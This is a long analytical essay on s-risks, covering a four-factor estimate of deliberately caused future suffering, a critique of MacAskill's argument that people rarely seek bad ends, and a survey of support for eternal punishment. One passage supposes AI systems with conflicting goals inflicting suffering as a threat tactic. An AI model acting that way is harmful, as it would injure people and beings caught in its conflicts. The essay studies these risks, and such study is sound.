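# How likely and how large is future suffering caused on purpose, and how stable are the estimates?

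## What the estimate consists of

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk that the future will contain suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far", as *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) puts it. The idea came from researchers of the long-term future who thought their field focused too narrowly on human extinction, since a civilisation might survive, spread through space, and fill part of it with misery. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) requires an s-risk to exceed present suffering by several orders of magnitude. It therefore leaves out even factory farming, though the meat industry already kills about 70 billion land animals a year, according to figures cited in DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*.

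Baumann sorts s-risks by how the suffering would come about. In an incidental s-risk, an efficient way of reaching some other goal produces a great deal of suffering that nobody seeks, as the cheapest way of supplying meat makes animals miserable. A natural s-risk involves no powerful agent; the usual example is wild animals living with hunger and disease on many planets. In an agential s-risk, somebody intends the harm. Baumann worries least about the natural type, since astronomers have found no sign of life elsewhere, and leaves open which type accounts for most of the expected suffering.

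One argument for singling out agential suffering is that intended harm could become the main kind left if deaths from infection and starvation keep falling, as they have since 1800. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on zealous political and religious movements, a technologically mature civilisation would control its surroundings so thoroughly that outcomes would depend mainly on what powerful agents want. This argument seems to me only half right, because control over nature removes only the harms that powerful agents dislike. Harms they tolerate can grow, as factory farming did along with technology. DiGiovanni also thinks any given agent is unlikely to have deliberately creating suffering as a goal.

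### Which harms count

An agent (a person, group, state or machine) may want suffering for its own sake or as a punishment, or may inflict it to carry out a threat. From here on, "deliberate destroyer" means an agent that causes suffering or other great harm for any of these reasons.

*David Althaus's Shortform* distinguishes the first two motives. Sadists may simply enjoy hurting others, while fanatics may believe that wrongdoers deserve extreme suffering, and they can count everyone outside their faith, which is most of humanity, as wrongdoers. Retributivism is the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, whether or not their suffering does any further good.

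Jim Buhler, who writes on s-risks, uses "sadism" for both cruelty for its own sake and the retributive kind. He defines it as an intrinsic preference that there be more suffering, either always or only in certain contexts, such as when the victim seems to deserve it. Someone who wants a murderer to suffer, and finds it fair when he does, fits this definition even if the thought gives no enjoyment. Psychologists usually use the word more narrowly. The Association for Psychological Science's *Everyday Sadists Take Pleasure In Others’ Pain* describes experiments on "everyday sadism" in which participants could blast an opponent with white noise. Among those who scored high on a "dark" personality trait, only the sadists turned up the noise on learning that the opponent would not fight back, and only they would spend extra time and effort for the chance to do it. Because the victims were innocent,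 the result is evidence about cruelty for its own sake but not about retribution.

Sadism also differs from spite, which is a motive to frustrate what other agents want. An heir who secretly burns his brother's manuscripts out of spite succeeds even if the brother never finds out, but a sadist would succeed only if the brother grieved. The two motives often occur together, since people commonly thwart others in order to upset them. Spite may be useful in a way that sadism is not, because an agent known to retaliate even when doing so harms it is harder to bully. For an estimate of suffering, spite matters only to the extent that the thwarting hurts.

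An agent can carry out a threat with neither motive. DiGiovanni describes AI systems with conflicting goals that fail to reach a compromise and then do harm as a tactic, although none of them values harm and all of them end up worse off. These cases belong with the agential ones because the tactic relies on the suffering itself. A rough test is whether the agent would accept a painless substitute that was no harder to obtain. A meat producer would accept one, but someone punishing an enemy would not, nor would someone whose threat depends on the other side's horror at the pain.

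The test also helps with borderline cases. Baumann lists cruel entertainment that uses sentient artificial minds among the incidental s-risks. That is right if the audience wants spectacle and would be as happy with unfeeling actors, but not if it wants the pain to be real. The same distinction applies to slavery. DiGiovanni treats most of the suffering that slaveholders caused as unintended, but makes an exception for corporal punishment.

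### Wanting people dead and wanting them to suffer

Much of the literature on dangerous agents concerns goals other than causing suffering. In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) distinguishes four goals that such agents might have: to kill a large part of the human population, to destroy civilisation, to set off global violence or an apocalyptic war, and to cause human extinction. In this scheme, goals are largely independent of motives. Two groups might both want extinction, one out of hatred and the other out of concern for the biosphere, and two groups with the same religious motive might have different goals.

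None of the four goals is to make people suffer for a long time. Extinction may involve terrible deaths, but it cannot kill more people than are alive, and no human is left to suffer afterwards. It therefore ranks low on a scale that measures only suffering, though someone who values the good that a long future could hold will count it as an immense loss. An apocalyptic war could cause more suffering, particularly if it dragged on between powers able to settle space. The collapse of civilisation might leave survivors in misery for generations, though only on one planet.

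The people who would pursue these ends differ too. *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) imagines a world in which every citizen has a doomsday button and asks who would press it. Anyone who wants human extinction must be willing to die and must want everyone else dead. Torres concludes that this rules out most states and political terrorists, including North Korea and al-Qaeda, because they want to survive and to change humanity.

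This is reassuring about extinction but much less so about suffering. An agent who wants others to suffer needs living victims, and usually needs to stay in power or leave successors there. A regime's wish to survive excludes it from Torres's list, but that wish is close to a requirement for a list of agents who would cause suffering on purpose.

### The four factors

To say how much suffering to expect from deliberate destroyers, one needs a yardstick. Worst possible badness is the suffering that would exist if all accessible resources went into producing as much of it as possible. It corresponds to what the philosopher William MacAskill calls anti-eutopia, the opposite of the best possible future, or eutopia, with badness measured in suffering only. The expected amount, as a fraction of that maximum, is a product:

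expected suffering ÷ worst possible badness = probability of lasting power × control share × devoted share × severity fraction

The probability of lasting power is the chance that deliberate destroyers come to hold resources for a long time, even if they don't rule everything. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* considers futures in which several powers persist side by side, and points out that fanatics with only 1% of the accessible universe could still cause astronomical suffering.

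The control share is the fraction of all the resources used over a civilisation's whole history that destroyers control. If they control half of everything during an age in which the civilisation uses a tenth of what it will ever use, and nothing at other times, their control share is 5%.

The devoted share is the part of what destroyers control that they spend on causing suffering. It will be less than the whole, because they also have to feed supporters, defend borders and pursue whatever else they care about. Finally, the severity fraction is the suffering that a unit of these devoted resources produces, divided by the most that a unit could produce. A prison that holds few people, or holds them in conditions far short of the worst, has a low severity fraction.

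The control share is the fraction of all resources that destroyers control, and the devoted share is the fraction of destroyers' resources spent on suffering. Their product is therefore the fraction of all resources spent on suffering. The severity fraction converts this into a fraction of the worst possible suffering. The calculation assumes that the civilisation eventually uses nearly all the resources it could reach. If it uses only half, the result needs halving too.

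Control share, devoted share and severity fraction are all conditional on destroyers having gained lasting power, and are easy to confuse with averages over all futures. Suppose the chance of lasting power is 1% and the control share, given lasting power, is 10%. Averaged over all futures, including the 99% in which destroyers don't gain lasting power, the control share is 0.1%. That average already includes the 1% chance, so multiplying it by 1% again gives an answer a hundred times too small.

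Other double counts are less obvious. A tyranny's short duration can lower either the probability of *lasting* power or the control share, but it must not lower both. Under a looser standard for "lasting power", more regimes qualify and their typical control share is smaller, so one writer's probability may not be compatible with another's control share. Overheads such as guards and walls can also be subtracted twice. If they count as devoted resources, they reduce the suffering per unit and so belong in the severity fraction. If they are left out of the devoted share, the severity fraction should not be lowered for them as well. The chance that a threat is carried out belongs in the probability, because an agent who only threatens is not yet a destroyer. When a sadistic ruler imposes forced labour for its output and is indifferent to the pain, the suffering is incidental and stays out of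 the product.

### An illustration

The numbers below are invented, and only show how the arithmetic behaves.

| Factor | Small case | Large case | Large ÷ small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of lasting power | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| Control share | 10% | 100% | 10 |
| Devoted share | 1% | 50% | 50 |
| Severity fraction | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Expected fraction of the worst possible | 0.0001% (one millionth) | 0.25% | 2,500 |

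Two people could agree that destroyers have a 1% chance of lasting power and still differ by a factor of 2,500 in how much suffering they expect. The largest contribution to the gap in this example, a factor of 50, comes from the devoted share, which nobody can infer from a forecast of coups or dictatorships. Using a single value for each factor also hides how unsure people are about it, and that uncertainty can itself change the total.

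The products are expected values, so they are averages over possible futures and don't describe any particular one. Destroyers would contribute nothing unless they gained lasting power, in which case they would cause one ten-thousandth of the worst possible suffering in the small case and a quarter of it in the large case.

One millionth of the worst possible outcome would still be an enormous amount of suffering. Sotala and Gloor cite published estimates that a single star might support 10^25 minds and that humanity might settle tens of millions of galaxies. For one such star, a millionth of the worst possible outcome is equivalent to 10^19 minds in the worst condition that minds of that kind can be in. About 10^11 human beings have ever been born, so the victims around this one star would outnumber them a hundred million to one. At the 2020 rate, the meat industry would need about 140 million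 years to kill as many land animals. Counting insects and other small wild creatures makes the comparison closer for one star, but ten million galaxies with a billion such stars each would multiply the number of victims by 10^16.

Sotala and Gloor call a case like this an astronomical suffering outcome, in which only a fraction of the population suffers terribly and most lives may be happy, but the total suffering still far exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history.

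The figure of 10^25 assumes minds that run on computers, and DiGiovanni notes that philosophers disagree about whether such minds could suffer. If they cannot, the number of possible victims falls by many orders of magnitude. The worst possible badness falls too, so the fraction could stay at one millionth while the gap between future and past suffering became much smaller. Whether the label applies would also depend on the definition. DiGiovanni quotes an older definition that requires the suffering to be "cosmically significant", which he explains as significant relative to the scale of the long-term future. A future at one millionth of the worst possible could easily pass Sotala and Gloor's test but fail this one.

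## The argument that people rarely seek bad outcomes for their own sake

The chance that deliberate destroyers gain lasting power depends partly on how many agents want suffering. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), a defence of longtermism, William MacAskill gives a general reason to expect few such agents. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. In Chapter 9, MacAskill considers whether that future will be good or bad on balance. The answer matters to longtermists because preventing human extinction could do more harm than good if the future would contain more bad than good.

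### From motives to the value of the future

MacAskill argues that people sometimes produce good things because the things are good, but "rarely produce bad things just because they are bad". Atrocities seem to count against the second half of this claim, but he answers that even the worst of them were typically a means to some other end, or a side effect of pursuing one. He suggests that sadistic acts may have served partly to maintain power and signal status. According to the *End Notes* to *What We Owe The Future*, a paragraph of this discussion borrows from a 2020 post by David Althaus and Tobias Baumann on malevolent leaders, so he had considered the hard cases. The philosophers Persson and Savulescu (2024) accept the difference in motives, even though their paper in the journal *Bioethics*, *On the prospects of longtermism*, is a critical reply.

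MacAskill infers from this difference that eutopia is much more likely than anti-eutopia. In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation he co-founded, he explained this inference by asking how each could come about. In his account, eutopia could come about if people get through the coming dangers, deliberate for a long time about what is best, and then try to achieve it. Anti-eutopia would require everyone to get together and decide to make the worst possible world. The dystopias he finds realistic serve some other end, so they would presumably be much less bad than the worst possible world.

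He concedes that anti-eutopia would be much worse than eutopia would be good, because the worst experiences people can have are much worse than the best are good. He says this "gives grounds for pessimism", but he thinks the difference in likelihood matters more. He concludes only that there is some reason to think the expected value of the future is positive. In the interview he called both the historical and the theoretical arguments "pretty weak" as evidence, though he later described the argument from motives as very powerful.

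The scarcity of sadists also matters to MacAskill's hopes for bargaining. Suppose power is widely spread, technology has made everyone rich, and some people create workers to build great monuments for them. Altruists could ask those people to make the workers happy, and they would give up little by agreeing. *Convergence and Compromise*, a later essay MacAskill co-wrote for the research organisation Forethought, argues that trade or compromise of this general kind is the most likely route to a mostly great future if such futures are hard to reach, though only under the right conditions. The people who want monuments can agree easily because they gain nothing from the workers' misery. A ruler who wanted the workers to suffer would have to give up what he valued, and would demand much more in return.

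### How much likelier the best future must be

Suppose eutopia has a value of 1 and anti-eutopia a value of −k, so that the worst future is k times as bad as the best is good. If their probabilities are p and q, together they contribute p − kq to the expected value of the future, which is positive only if p ÷ q is greater than k. For example, if the worst future is ten times as bad as the best is good, MacAskill's weighing comes out positive only if the best is more than ten times as likely as the worst.

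| k | Break-even chance of anti-eutopia if eutopia has a 10% chance | Break-even chance if eutopia has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.001% |

MacAskill holds that eutopia is much likelier than anti-eutopia, but also that anti-eutopia is much worse than eutopia is good. Whether the good outweighs the bad in expectation depends on which of these two ratios is larger, and the difference in motives cannot settle that. Some philosophers hold that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. On their view, no ratio of probabilities would be high enough for eutopia to outweigh the risk of anti-eutopia.

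The table also shows that the worst future has to be less likely if the best one is unlikely. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, another essay that MacAskill co-wrote, argues that the future could fall far short of what humanity could have achieved, even if humanity avoids obvious catastrophes and creates a world of abundance. But the best future isn't necessarily unlikely just because few possible futures are that good. Forethought points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to make them.

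Anti-eutopia, like eutopia, is a narrow target. If both are hard to hit by accident, eutopia can be more likely only if the people who aim at the good are more numerous, more powerful or more competent than those who aim at the bad. This makes any error in the premise about people's motives more serious.

### Persson and Savulescu's reply

Persson and Savulescu grant that people may never produce bad things simply because they are bad. They reason that pleasure by itself seems to attract people, so something else about the situation must explain any hostility towards it. But they deny that this makes the future likely to be good.

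One of their objections is that the comparison leaves out every future between the extremes. Eutopia could be much more likely than anti-eutopia, but a moderately bad future could still be the most likely of all. The break-even calculation then needs a third term, the probability of all other futures multiplied by their average value.

Suppose eutopia has a value of 1 and a 1% chance, anti-eutopia has a 0.01% chance, and k is 10, so anti-eutopia is ten times as bad as eutopia is good. Eutopia is then a hundred times as likely as anti-eutopia, which is ten times the break-even ratio, and the two extremes add 0.009 to the expected value. The remaining futures have a combined probability of 98.99%. If their average value is −0.01, they contribute about −0.0099, and the total is about −0.0009.

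In the interview MacAskill said that futures in which humanity loses almost all its potential would have a value close to zero, perhaps slightly positive or slightly negative. In this example a slightly negative value is enough to reverse the answer. He argues separately that the ordinary futures will be fairly good because most beings in them will be able to run their own lives. People want good lives and can act to get them, and human wellbeing has risen since the Industrial Revolution. Farmed animals cannot do this, and their lives have become much worse, but he thinks it unlikely that the distant future will contain very large numbers of beings in their position. He also says that digital minds, if they turn out to be sentient, are by default on course to remain property. In a future full of such minds, most beings would not run their own lives.

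Persson and Savulescu also argue that harming is easier than benefiting. A body or an ecosystem depends on many parts working together, so damage to one part can destroy the whole. Anyone with a car could kill or injure many people by driving into a crowd, but hardly anyone could save as many. Nobody has invented a device that does as much good as a nuclear weapon does harm. Because people favour themselves and those close to them, they are liable to do great harm to strangers for smaller gains to their own circle. Their mistakes with powerful technology are also more likely to hurt than to help. A hellish future could therefore arise even if nobody wanted one.

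This is a good reason to expect harm, but much of that harm is death, and Persson and Savulescu count the good life that the dead would have had as part of the damage. A measure of suffering alone leaves out that loss, as it does with extinction. For vast numbers of beings to live in misery for millions of years, somebody also has to keep supplying them with food or electricity and repairing their prisons. When misery is a by-product of something useful, the useful product provides the resources for this upkeep, as meat sales do on factory farms, but deliberate destroyers have to use their own.

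The ease of causing harm is therefore a reason to worry more about incidental suffering and moderately bad futures. It is a much weaker reason to expect anti-eutopia, because accidents and careless self-interest don't tend to produce the worst possible outcome.

### Whether good intentions would last

MacAskill's evidence about motives comes from people who have lived so far, but his argument needs the pattern to hold over a future that might last millions of years or more. His own examples show how much values can change. He imagines a very powerful technology arriving in second-century Rome, when some people owned slaves and the elite loved watching people be disembowelled in the Colosseum. He says he would worry about a Nero or a Caligula developing artificial general intelligence, AI that can do a very wide range of tasks. He also thinks the world could well have reached its present level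 of technology with slavery still widespread.

Roman slavery fits his account of atrocities, since most owners wanted labour. The arena is harder to explain this way, because some spectators may have wanted the harm to be real.

Future people might also have different minds. Everyone in the historical record had roughly the same kind of brain, and the human inclination to cooperate with strangers stems from how that brain evolved. If people learn to alter temperament with drugs, by changing genes, or by editing minds that run on computers, each generation will choose further changes with a temperament that earlier generations altered. A population that made itself less anxious might become more impulsive and then choose its next changes impulsively. A government that engineered its citizens to conform might make them more hostile to outsiders.

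The possibility that human motives will change moves the odds of the two extremes closer together. It is no reason to expect cruelty to become more common than kindness, since people might equally make themselves gentler. Suppose that with human motives as they are, eutopia has a 1% chance and anti-eutopia a 0.001% chance, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. If there is also a 10% chance that motives will change beyond prediction, and each extreme would then have a 1% chance, the overall probability of anti-eutopia rises to about 0.1% and the ratio drops to about 10 to 1.

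The size of the drop depends on that last assumption, which may be too pessimistic because minds with unpredictable aims might rarely aim at either extreme. If each extreme had only a 0.01% chance in a world of changed motives, the ratio would fall to about 470 to 1, which is still well above k unless k is in the hundreds.

### Suffering that people regard as good

Persson and Savulescu write that anger can grow into fury, while gratitude has no such extreme, and that this capacity for anger creates a considerable risk of excessive vengeance. Someone who takes revenge usually wants the offender to suffer. If the risk of vengeance is considerable, people may seek suffering as an end more often than Persson and Savulescu's concession to MacAskill implies.

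An avenger could say that he wants justice and sees nothing bad in it. So could a retributivist who wants murderers to suffer, or someone who thinks an enemy tribe or sect deserves its misery. MacAskill allows for something like this when he says that people can mistakenly think they are doing good when they are doing harm. Whether such people are counterexamples to his premise depends on how one reads "just because they are bad".

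Read literally, seeking a bad outcome for its own sake means wanting it because one sees it as bad. Hardly anyone does this, and retributivists certainly don't. On this reading, MacAskill can accept that retributivists consider the suffering they seek good and still keep his premise. But the premise then gives little reason to think terrible futures are unlikely, because a regime that torments heretics in the belief that they deserve it can cause as much suffering as one that torments them out of malice.

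The premise supports his conclusion only if it means that people rarely want, as an end, things that are in fact bad, such as suffering. On that reading, a retributivist is a real counterexample. We need evidence from surveys and history to estimate how rare such people are, because we can't work it out from the meaning of "bad".

Retributivists consider suffering part of justice, so they would object that a criminal given a painless substitute had got away with it. This counts against the possible defence that they seek justice and that suffering is merely the means to it.

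A better defence of MacAskill's argument is that most people limit retribution. They want punishment to be proportionate to the wrong, and they want innocent people to do well. A world that followed their wishes would have harsh prisons but would still be far from anti-eutopia. It would come closer if its rulers thought endless torment was proportionate, held whole populations guilty, or created new victims to punish. Retributive motives can therefore make deliberate suffering common while the very worst future remains improbable.

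Better knowledge might not weaken these motives. People who knew all the facts might give up cruelties that rest on false beliefs, but MacAskill doubts that most moral disagreement is of this kind. He thinks moral ideals drive empirical beliefs, rather than the reverse. He knows of many people who gained power and wanted to lock in their ideology at once, but of none who immediately hired advisers to help them change it.

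### From rare motives to a probability

MacAskill's distinction between ends and means differs from the distinction between deliberate and incidental suffering, because people can deliberately cause suffering as a means. A regime that tortures prisoners to frighten everyone else fits his account of how atrocities happen, since it uses suffering as a means. The suffering is still deliberate, because a painless substitute would not frighten anyone. Even if no ruler in history had sought bad outcomes for their own sake, many would still have caused suffering on purpose.

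People also act from mixed motives. A sadistic ruler may torture people partly to gain power and status, but his cruelty may make the torture longer or more painful than keeping power requires. Treating all of the torture as a means to power would overlook this extra suffering.

A faction that wanted to cause suffering could do great harm with only a share of all resources, so it would not need the universal agreement to bring about anti-eutopia that MacAskill finds so implausible. If value is proportional to the resources spent on it and k is 100, a faction that spent 1% of all resources on the worst possible suffering would cancel out all the good that everyone else could do with the other 99%.

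A positive expected value for the future would not show that expected suffering is small either. The break-even calculation weighs good outcomes against bad ones, so a higher chance of eutopia can improve the balance even if the chance of deliberate destroyers stays the same.

The argument justifies starting from a low probability. If few people want others to suffer as an end in itself, then, other things being equal, few of those who gain power will want it. But "rarely" could mean one person in a hundred or one in a million, which differ by a factor of 10,000.

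## How many people want others to suffer

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by David Althaus and his co-authors, reports a survey that asked 3,082 adults in six countries whether evil people should suffer extreme pain forever. The analysis covers the 1,084 who passed quality checks. On the main measure, between 11% and 25% of these people, depending on the country, both wanted humanity to create hell if it doesn't exist and thought that at least 1% of people deserved endless pain. If the answers are sincere, many people want others to suffer, at least when the others seem to deserve it.

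### The survey

The participants lived in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. They rated three statements on a seven-point scale, and a rating of 5 or more counted as agreement. One statement was that if hell didn't exist, or stopped existing, "we should create it" to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. The other two didn't mention hell. One was that the world should have a system that "makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever", and the other was that the participant would create such a system if they could.

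Althaus and colleagues required more than agreement before counting a participant as "consistent and concerning". The participant also had to choose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and say that at least 1% of all people deserve unbearable pain forever. The first question had eleven options, which began with "Not at all" and included minutes, hours and millions of years. The second used a slider from 0% to 100%.

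| Statement | Agreed (US, UK) | Agreed (China, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Turkey) | Met all three conditions (US, UK, Pakistan) | Met all three conditions (China, Saudi Arabia, Turkey) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We should create hell if there is none | 18–20% | 51–57% | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have such a system | 13–18% | 39–53% | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 15% | 35–52% | 7–11% | 16–23% |

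The extra conditions greatly reduce the share of people who qualify, especially outside the US and UK. In Pakistan, 51% agreed that we should create hell, 25% agreed and also chose "Forever", and 10.5% met all three conditions.

Some participants who didn't meet every condition contradicted themselves, but others may have been consistent. For example, someone who wants eternal torment for a few thousand war criminals would fail the last condition, because 1% of humanity is about 80 million people. The main measure leaves such people out, although they do want others to suffer. However, more than half of participants said that at least 1% of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever, and a quarter said at least 7%.

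### Careless answers

People who take online surveys for money have a reason to rush, so Althaus and colleagues kept only participants who passed two attention checks, said they had answered honestly and gave a valid age. They also asked, on separate pages, what proportion of people deserve extremely happy lives and what proportion deserve unbearable pain forever, and dropped anyone whose two answers added up to more than 110%. These rules removed about 65% of participants overall and 87% in Pakistan. Even stricter rules, which left 748 people, gave similar but somewhat less punitive results.

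Soon after publication, a reader pointed to a supplementary table in which a quarter of the Chinese participants said that at least 58% of humanity deserves eternal pain, and suspected a mix-up or random clicking. The survey team replied that the table covered 2,980 people, including most of those who had failed the checks. Among the Chinese participants who passed, a quarter said that at least 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, deserves it. Another reader replied that if so many Chinese participants had answered carelessly, the answers from those who passed were probably also noisier than the American and British ones.

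The team's main defence was that few people could meet all three conditions by accident, and the arithmetic supports this. Someone who clicked at random would have a 3 in 7 chance of agreeing with the hell statement, a 1 in 11 chance of choosing "Forever", and near certainty of setting the slider to 1% or more, which gives a combined chance of about 4%. Random clicking would therefore pull the results down towards 4%, so it can't explain rates of 11% to 25%.

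Careless answers that all lean in one direction are harder to rule out. A participant who always chose the far end of the scale would meet all three conditions. The check on the two percentages catches some of these people, because they would have put both figures at 100%. Althaus and colleagues raise another possibility that could get past every check. Hurried participants may have taken every question to be asking whether they were for or against evil people, and answered "against" as strongly as they could.

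The team also reported that the main result held up when they put all the excluded people back in. If those people had clicked at random, adding them back would have cut an overall rate of, say, 16% to about 8%. As the rate held up, many of them must have been either more attentive than the checks suggested or careless in a way that favours harsh answers, so the result is less reassuring than it sounds.

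A smaller complaint was that some tables covered 1,036 people instead of 1,084. The team explained that they had tried other wordings of the hell and duration questions early in the study. Leaving out 48 people can't change the results much, but the choice of wording might, since "evil people" and "extreme suffering forever" both invite a strong reaction.

### The margin of error

The 1,084 participants average 181 per country. For a sample of that size, a rate of 12% has a standard error of √(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 181), or about 2.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about ±5 points. At a rate of 22%, the margin is ±6 points.

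The difference between two countries' rates has a wider margin of error than either rate alone. If one country is at 14% and another at 19%, the 5-point gap has a margin of nearly ±8 points, so it could easily be due to chance. A gap between 11% and 25% is too large to be easily explained that way. Pakistan's figure is probably the least certain. If the team recruited about the same number of people in each country, only about 67 Pakistanis passed the checks, and the 10.5% rate found among them would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 5% to 20%.

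These margins assume random samples, but the participants were volunteers on commercial platforms. Althaus and colleagues used Prolific for the American and British samples and Positly for the other four countries, where they also needed translations. Differences between countries may therefore partly reflect differences between platforms or languages. The choice of platform clearly matters, since 39% of the Americans on Prolific were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14% of a sample of Americans on Positly. The Positly figure is much closer to the one in representative surveys.

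The survey is evidence that roughly one in ten people or more support eternal torment in very different societies, including some where most people are not religious. I would not use it to rank countries, because it is weaker evidence for that.

### Cruelty for its own sake

The survey statements are about evil or deserving people, so agreement with them is evidence of a wish for retribution, not of a general taste for pain. To test how closely the two are related, Althaus and colleagues gave participants a short sadism questionnaire, chosen because none of its items mentions people who deserve to suffer. Sadism scores had a rank correlation of 0.25 with wanting to create hell. Several statements typical of fanaticism had slightly higher correlations, from 0.26 to 0.37. The highest was for the statement that society should always uphold the participant's core beliefs, whether or not other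 people agree with them.

A correlation of 0.25 suggests that the two measures overlap by roughly 6%, the square of the correlation. Noisy answers weaken correlations, so the true overlap is probably larger. Even so, most support for eternal punishment seems to come from something other than cruelty for its own sake.

It is harder to say how common that cruelty is, because the answer depends on which items a questionnaire includes. In various surveys, substantial numbers of people have agreed that hurting people would be exciting, or that they have hurt others for their own enjoyment. Other common items, such as finding fist fights exciting or humiliating people to keep them in line, are much weaker evidence. People can find fights exciting without wanting anyone to be in pain, and humiliation may be only a means of control. Someone can therefore get a high total score from such items without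 wanting anyone to suffer.

Experiments at least test what people do. Sadists' extra effort in the white-noise experiments is good evidence that the preference exists, since nobody works to obtain a mere side effect. But the harm was a blast of noise, and the effort required was small. Comparing high and low scorers also doesn't show what share of the population would make that effort, let alone work much harder to do something much worse.

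Outside the laboratory, some people send flashing images to strangers with epilepsy, hoping to trigger a seizure. This is hard to explain unless they want the victim to suffer, at least to some degree. Such cases show that people like this exist, but not how common they are.

Evidence of retribution is easier to find. In economic games, people take revenge even when they know they won't meet the other player again, so they can't be doing it to get better treatment next time. When people decide how severe a punishment should be, they also care more about whether it fits the offence than whether it would deter future harm. Together with the survey, this suggests that many more people want wrongdoers to suffer than want people to suffer regardless of what they have done.

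Both numbers could change. Children who torture animals are likely to be victims of abuse themselves, and repeated exposure to violent video games has predicted higher everyday sadism later. These correlations may not be causal, but they give some reason to think cruelty could become more or less common as people's circumstances change.

### Counting fanatics

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* also contains an estimate that 500 million to 1 billion people, or 6–12% of the world's population, are ideological fanatics. By this Althaus and colleagues mean people who are absolutely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into good and evil, and would use any means to win. Good data on all three are scarce, so they mostly rely on support for ideological violence, which usually goes with the other two. They add up four groups:

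| Group | Estimate | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Christian fundamentalists | 200–250 million | About 15% of African Christians accept violence against civilians in defence of Christianity; 20% of American adults think God calls Christians to "exercise dominion" over American society |
| Radical Muslims | About 400 million | 350 million support the death penalty for leaving Islam; 150 million think suicide bombing in defence of Islam is sometimes or often justified |
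| Extreme ethno-nationalists | 50–400 million | Very little usable data |
| Communists and other left-wing extremists | 5–50 million | A guess that 5–25% of the Chinese Communist Party's 100 million members are true believers |

The groups total about 650 million to 1.1 billion people, without adjusting for people who belong to more than one. Much of the evidence is old. The African figure is extrapolated from a survey of 19 countries in 2008 and 2009, and the figures on apostasy and suicide bombing come from a 2013 report that left out Saudi Arabia and Iran.

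The result depends heavily on what counts as wanting others to suffer. In Gallup polls between 2001 and 2007, 7% of the world's Muslims called the attacks of 11 September 2001 completely justified, but about 37% thought they were at least partly justified. Among 2 billion Muslims, 7% would be 140 million people and 37% would be 740 million. The American statement about dominion doesn't mention violence, and some of those who agree with it may only want to win elections. If we count only the Africans who accept violence against civilians and the Muslims who accept suicide bombing, and take the lowest estimates for nationalists and communists, the total is about 300 million people, or 4% of humanity.

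Althaus and colleagues find support for their range in other Gallup data, from 2008 to 2010, which imply that about 760 million adults thought individuals or small groups could sometimes be justified in targeting and killing civilians. That number falls within the range, but these adults might have had in mind a resistance movement under a brutal occupation as well as a holy war, so they may not be the people the range is meant to count.

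A more basic problem is that the number of fanatics is a poor substitute for the number of people who want others to suffer, even though the two groups overlap. Someone who wants apostates executed may not want them to suffer at length. People can also want others to suffer without being fanatics. China is among the countries with more support for creating hell, though most Chinese people are atheists or agnostics and, on this estimate, few are committed communists.

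### From a stated wish to an act

In the survey, nearly as many people said they would create a system of endless pain as said the world should have one. But the statement about creating one began with "If I could", so people could agree without considering the money, helpers and years of effort it would take. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that they would be ready to act.

Some people may also have agreed with the hell statement out of religious faith. Believers who think hell already exists have never had to consider building one, and may only mean that hell is just. Althaus and colleagues know of no serious theologian who has recommended using technology to create hells. They expect most theologians to consider the idea blasphemous, because Christianity and Islam reserve judgement for God. However, religion can't explain all of the support, because the two statements that don't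 mention hell received almost as much agreement.

Other participants may have thought of hell as a deterrent to crime and might be glad if nobody ever had to suffer. But if they carried out the threat, the suffering would still be deliberate.

People can also feel the wish strongly and reject it. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens his book *Behave* with a detailed fantasy of what he would like to do to Hitler, which leaves Hitler in endless agony. He insists he would never want to act on it. A survey question about evil people could easily prompt a similar fantasy in someone who would refuse to carry it out.

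Althaus and colleagues hope that the survey answers are not real commitments. But they warn that very powerful AI might make acting on a wish as quick and abstract as answering a survey, since the AI would ask what the user wants and then do it. They add that the crew who dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima probably could not have killed its civilians by hand. If they are right, we can rely less on effort and squeamishness to stop people from acting on such wishes. However, the argument applies only to people who control such an AI, who will be a small and unusual group.

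Seeing the victims would stop some people, because empathy and an instinctive aversion to harming others hold most of us back from violence. But these restraints don't work reliably on people who think the pain is deserved. Public torture and execution were common in parts of the Middle Ages, and fighters of the Islamic State group filmed themselves burning victims alive and proudly distributed the footage. The theologian Thomas Aquinas held that part of the saints' reward in heaven is to see the sufferings of the damned perfectly and rejoice in their punishment. Rulers can also avoid seeing the victims by leaving the violence to guards or machines.

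### Whether the wish would survive reflection

Some proposals for a good long-term future rely on people giving up their worst aims once they know more and have thought for longer. Althaus and colleagues doubt that this would work on fanatics, many of whom deny that knowing more should change their beliefs. For example, a man who regards scripture as the final word of God sees any revision as heresy, and becoming more like the person he wishes he were might make him more zealous.

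They imagine the leader of a theocratic state who gains control of a superintelligent AI in 2040, after a lifetime of overseeing torture and executions. To learn from the AI, he would have to accept that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. He might much prefer an AI that reshaped the world to fit his beliefs.

In surveys, many people say they would not let evidence overrule their faith. About 30% of Americans say they would keep their religious beliefs if science contradicted them. More than 90% of Pakistanis and more than half of Iranians say that religion is always right in such conflicts and that theirs is the only acceptable religion. But people could hold merciful beliefs just as stubbornly. Many Christian laypeople believe that God will eventually save everyone, or that unredeemed souls cease to exist instead of suffering forever, and the Sufi tradition in Islam emphasises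 mercy over retribution.

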